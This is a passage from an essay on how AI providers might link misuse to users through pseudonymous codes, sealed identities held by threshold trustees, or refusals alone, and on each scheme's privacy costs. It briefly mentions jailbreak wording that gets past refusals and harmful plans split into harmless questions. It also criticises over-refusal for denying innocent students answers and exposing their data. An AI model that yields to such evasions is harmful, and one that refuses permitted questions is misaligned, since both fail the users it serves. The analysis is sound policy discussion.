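3. Her phone also sends a code, N = H(k, provider), where H is a function that nobody can run backwards. The code is always the same for this provider and different for every other one.

The provider can link all her requests through the code N and ban her if she misuses the model, and she cannot return under a new code without a new credential. Anyone who steals the provider's records gets codes instead of passports. Two providers cannot tell from the codes that they share a customer, which protects her privacy but also makes it harder to follow an attacker from one provider to the other.

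The provider gives up the last step of the trace. After an attack, the log leads to a code and perhaps to a university, but the university cannot tell which of its scientists the code belongs to. The chance of conviction in Becker's formula falls sharply, so the credential works mainly by keeping people out and making bans last. Scientists also face less risk if they lend their credentials. And if only three people in a country hold a certain certificate, proving that you have it nearly identifies you.

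A sealed identity allows a user to be named at the end of a trace, but not by the provider. The user's phone encrypts her name so that only an independent trustee can read it, and proves to the provider that the encrypted name matches her credential. The provider stores the encrypted name. If a court is satisfied that she has committed a serious crime, it orders the trustee to decrypt it. An intruder would know that a court could identify him, so most of the deterrent remains.

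Everyone then has to trust the trustee, but several trustees can each hold part of the key. Suppose there are five, any three of them together can reveal a name, and each has a 5% chance of being hacked. If the hacks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three parts is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single trustee. Splitting the key gives much less protection against a government that can order all five to cooperate, so the trustees should be in more than one country. Having trustees in different countries would slow investigations, and a provider trying to stop an attack in progress may not be able to wait weeks.

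Neither method hides what the user writes. If the maintainer pastes in code with her email address at the top, the log identifies her even if the provider has sealed her name elsewhere. Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections for business customers focus on the content of conversations, and their cyber programmes still check individuals' identities directly. To keep an honest user's questions private, a provider would need to protect both the user's identity and the content of the conversation.

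### Is refusal kinder to privacy?

A system that relies only on refusals can delete each request after handling it, so courts and thieves can't obtain the conversation later. A virologist whose request is refused doesn't get an answer, but her name and research plans stay private.

A system has to inspect every request in order to refuse a few, so everyone's questions go through the same kind of automated reading as they would under tracing. The two approaches differ in what the provider keeps, but providers that refuse a lot also have reasons to keep a lot of data. Without records, they cannot find out which wording got past their refusals, or notice a harmful plan split into harmless questions. Fable 5 launched with both unusually broad refusals and 30-day retention, and Anthropic said in June that it needed the data to study and fix jailbreaks.

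Over-refusal can reduce the privacy of the people it affects. Anthropic may have a human review a flagged conversation and may keep it for more than 30 days, but it does neither with ordinary conversations. If the mistake that caused a refusal also triggers a flag, an innocent biology student loses her answer and gets less privacy than a student whose question was answered. If she then looks for an answer elsewhere, an open-weight model on her own computer would be more private than any provider, but a cheap reseller may save her questions and sell them.

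Refusal also limits what people can learn more severely than fear of surveillance does. The Wikipedia figures suggest that surveillance deterred perhaps one reader in nine, while refusing everyone stops all of them. But refusal affects only the requests it blocks. A log of all traffic may discourage people from asking about illness, politics or their marriages, topics that no provider would have refused to discuss.

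A provider could keep a log and ask for a sealed identity only when the classifier flags a request as sensitive. Most users would leave no lasting record, and those who did would know why. But the provider would have no lasting record of the mundane questions that a careful attacker can combine into a plan, which are what Anthropic and OpenAI most want to see.
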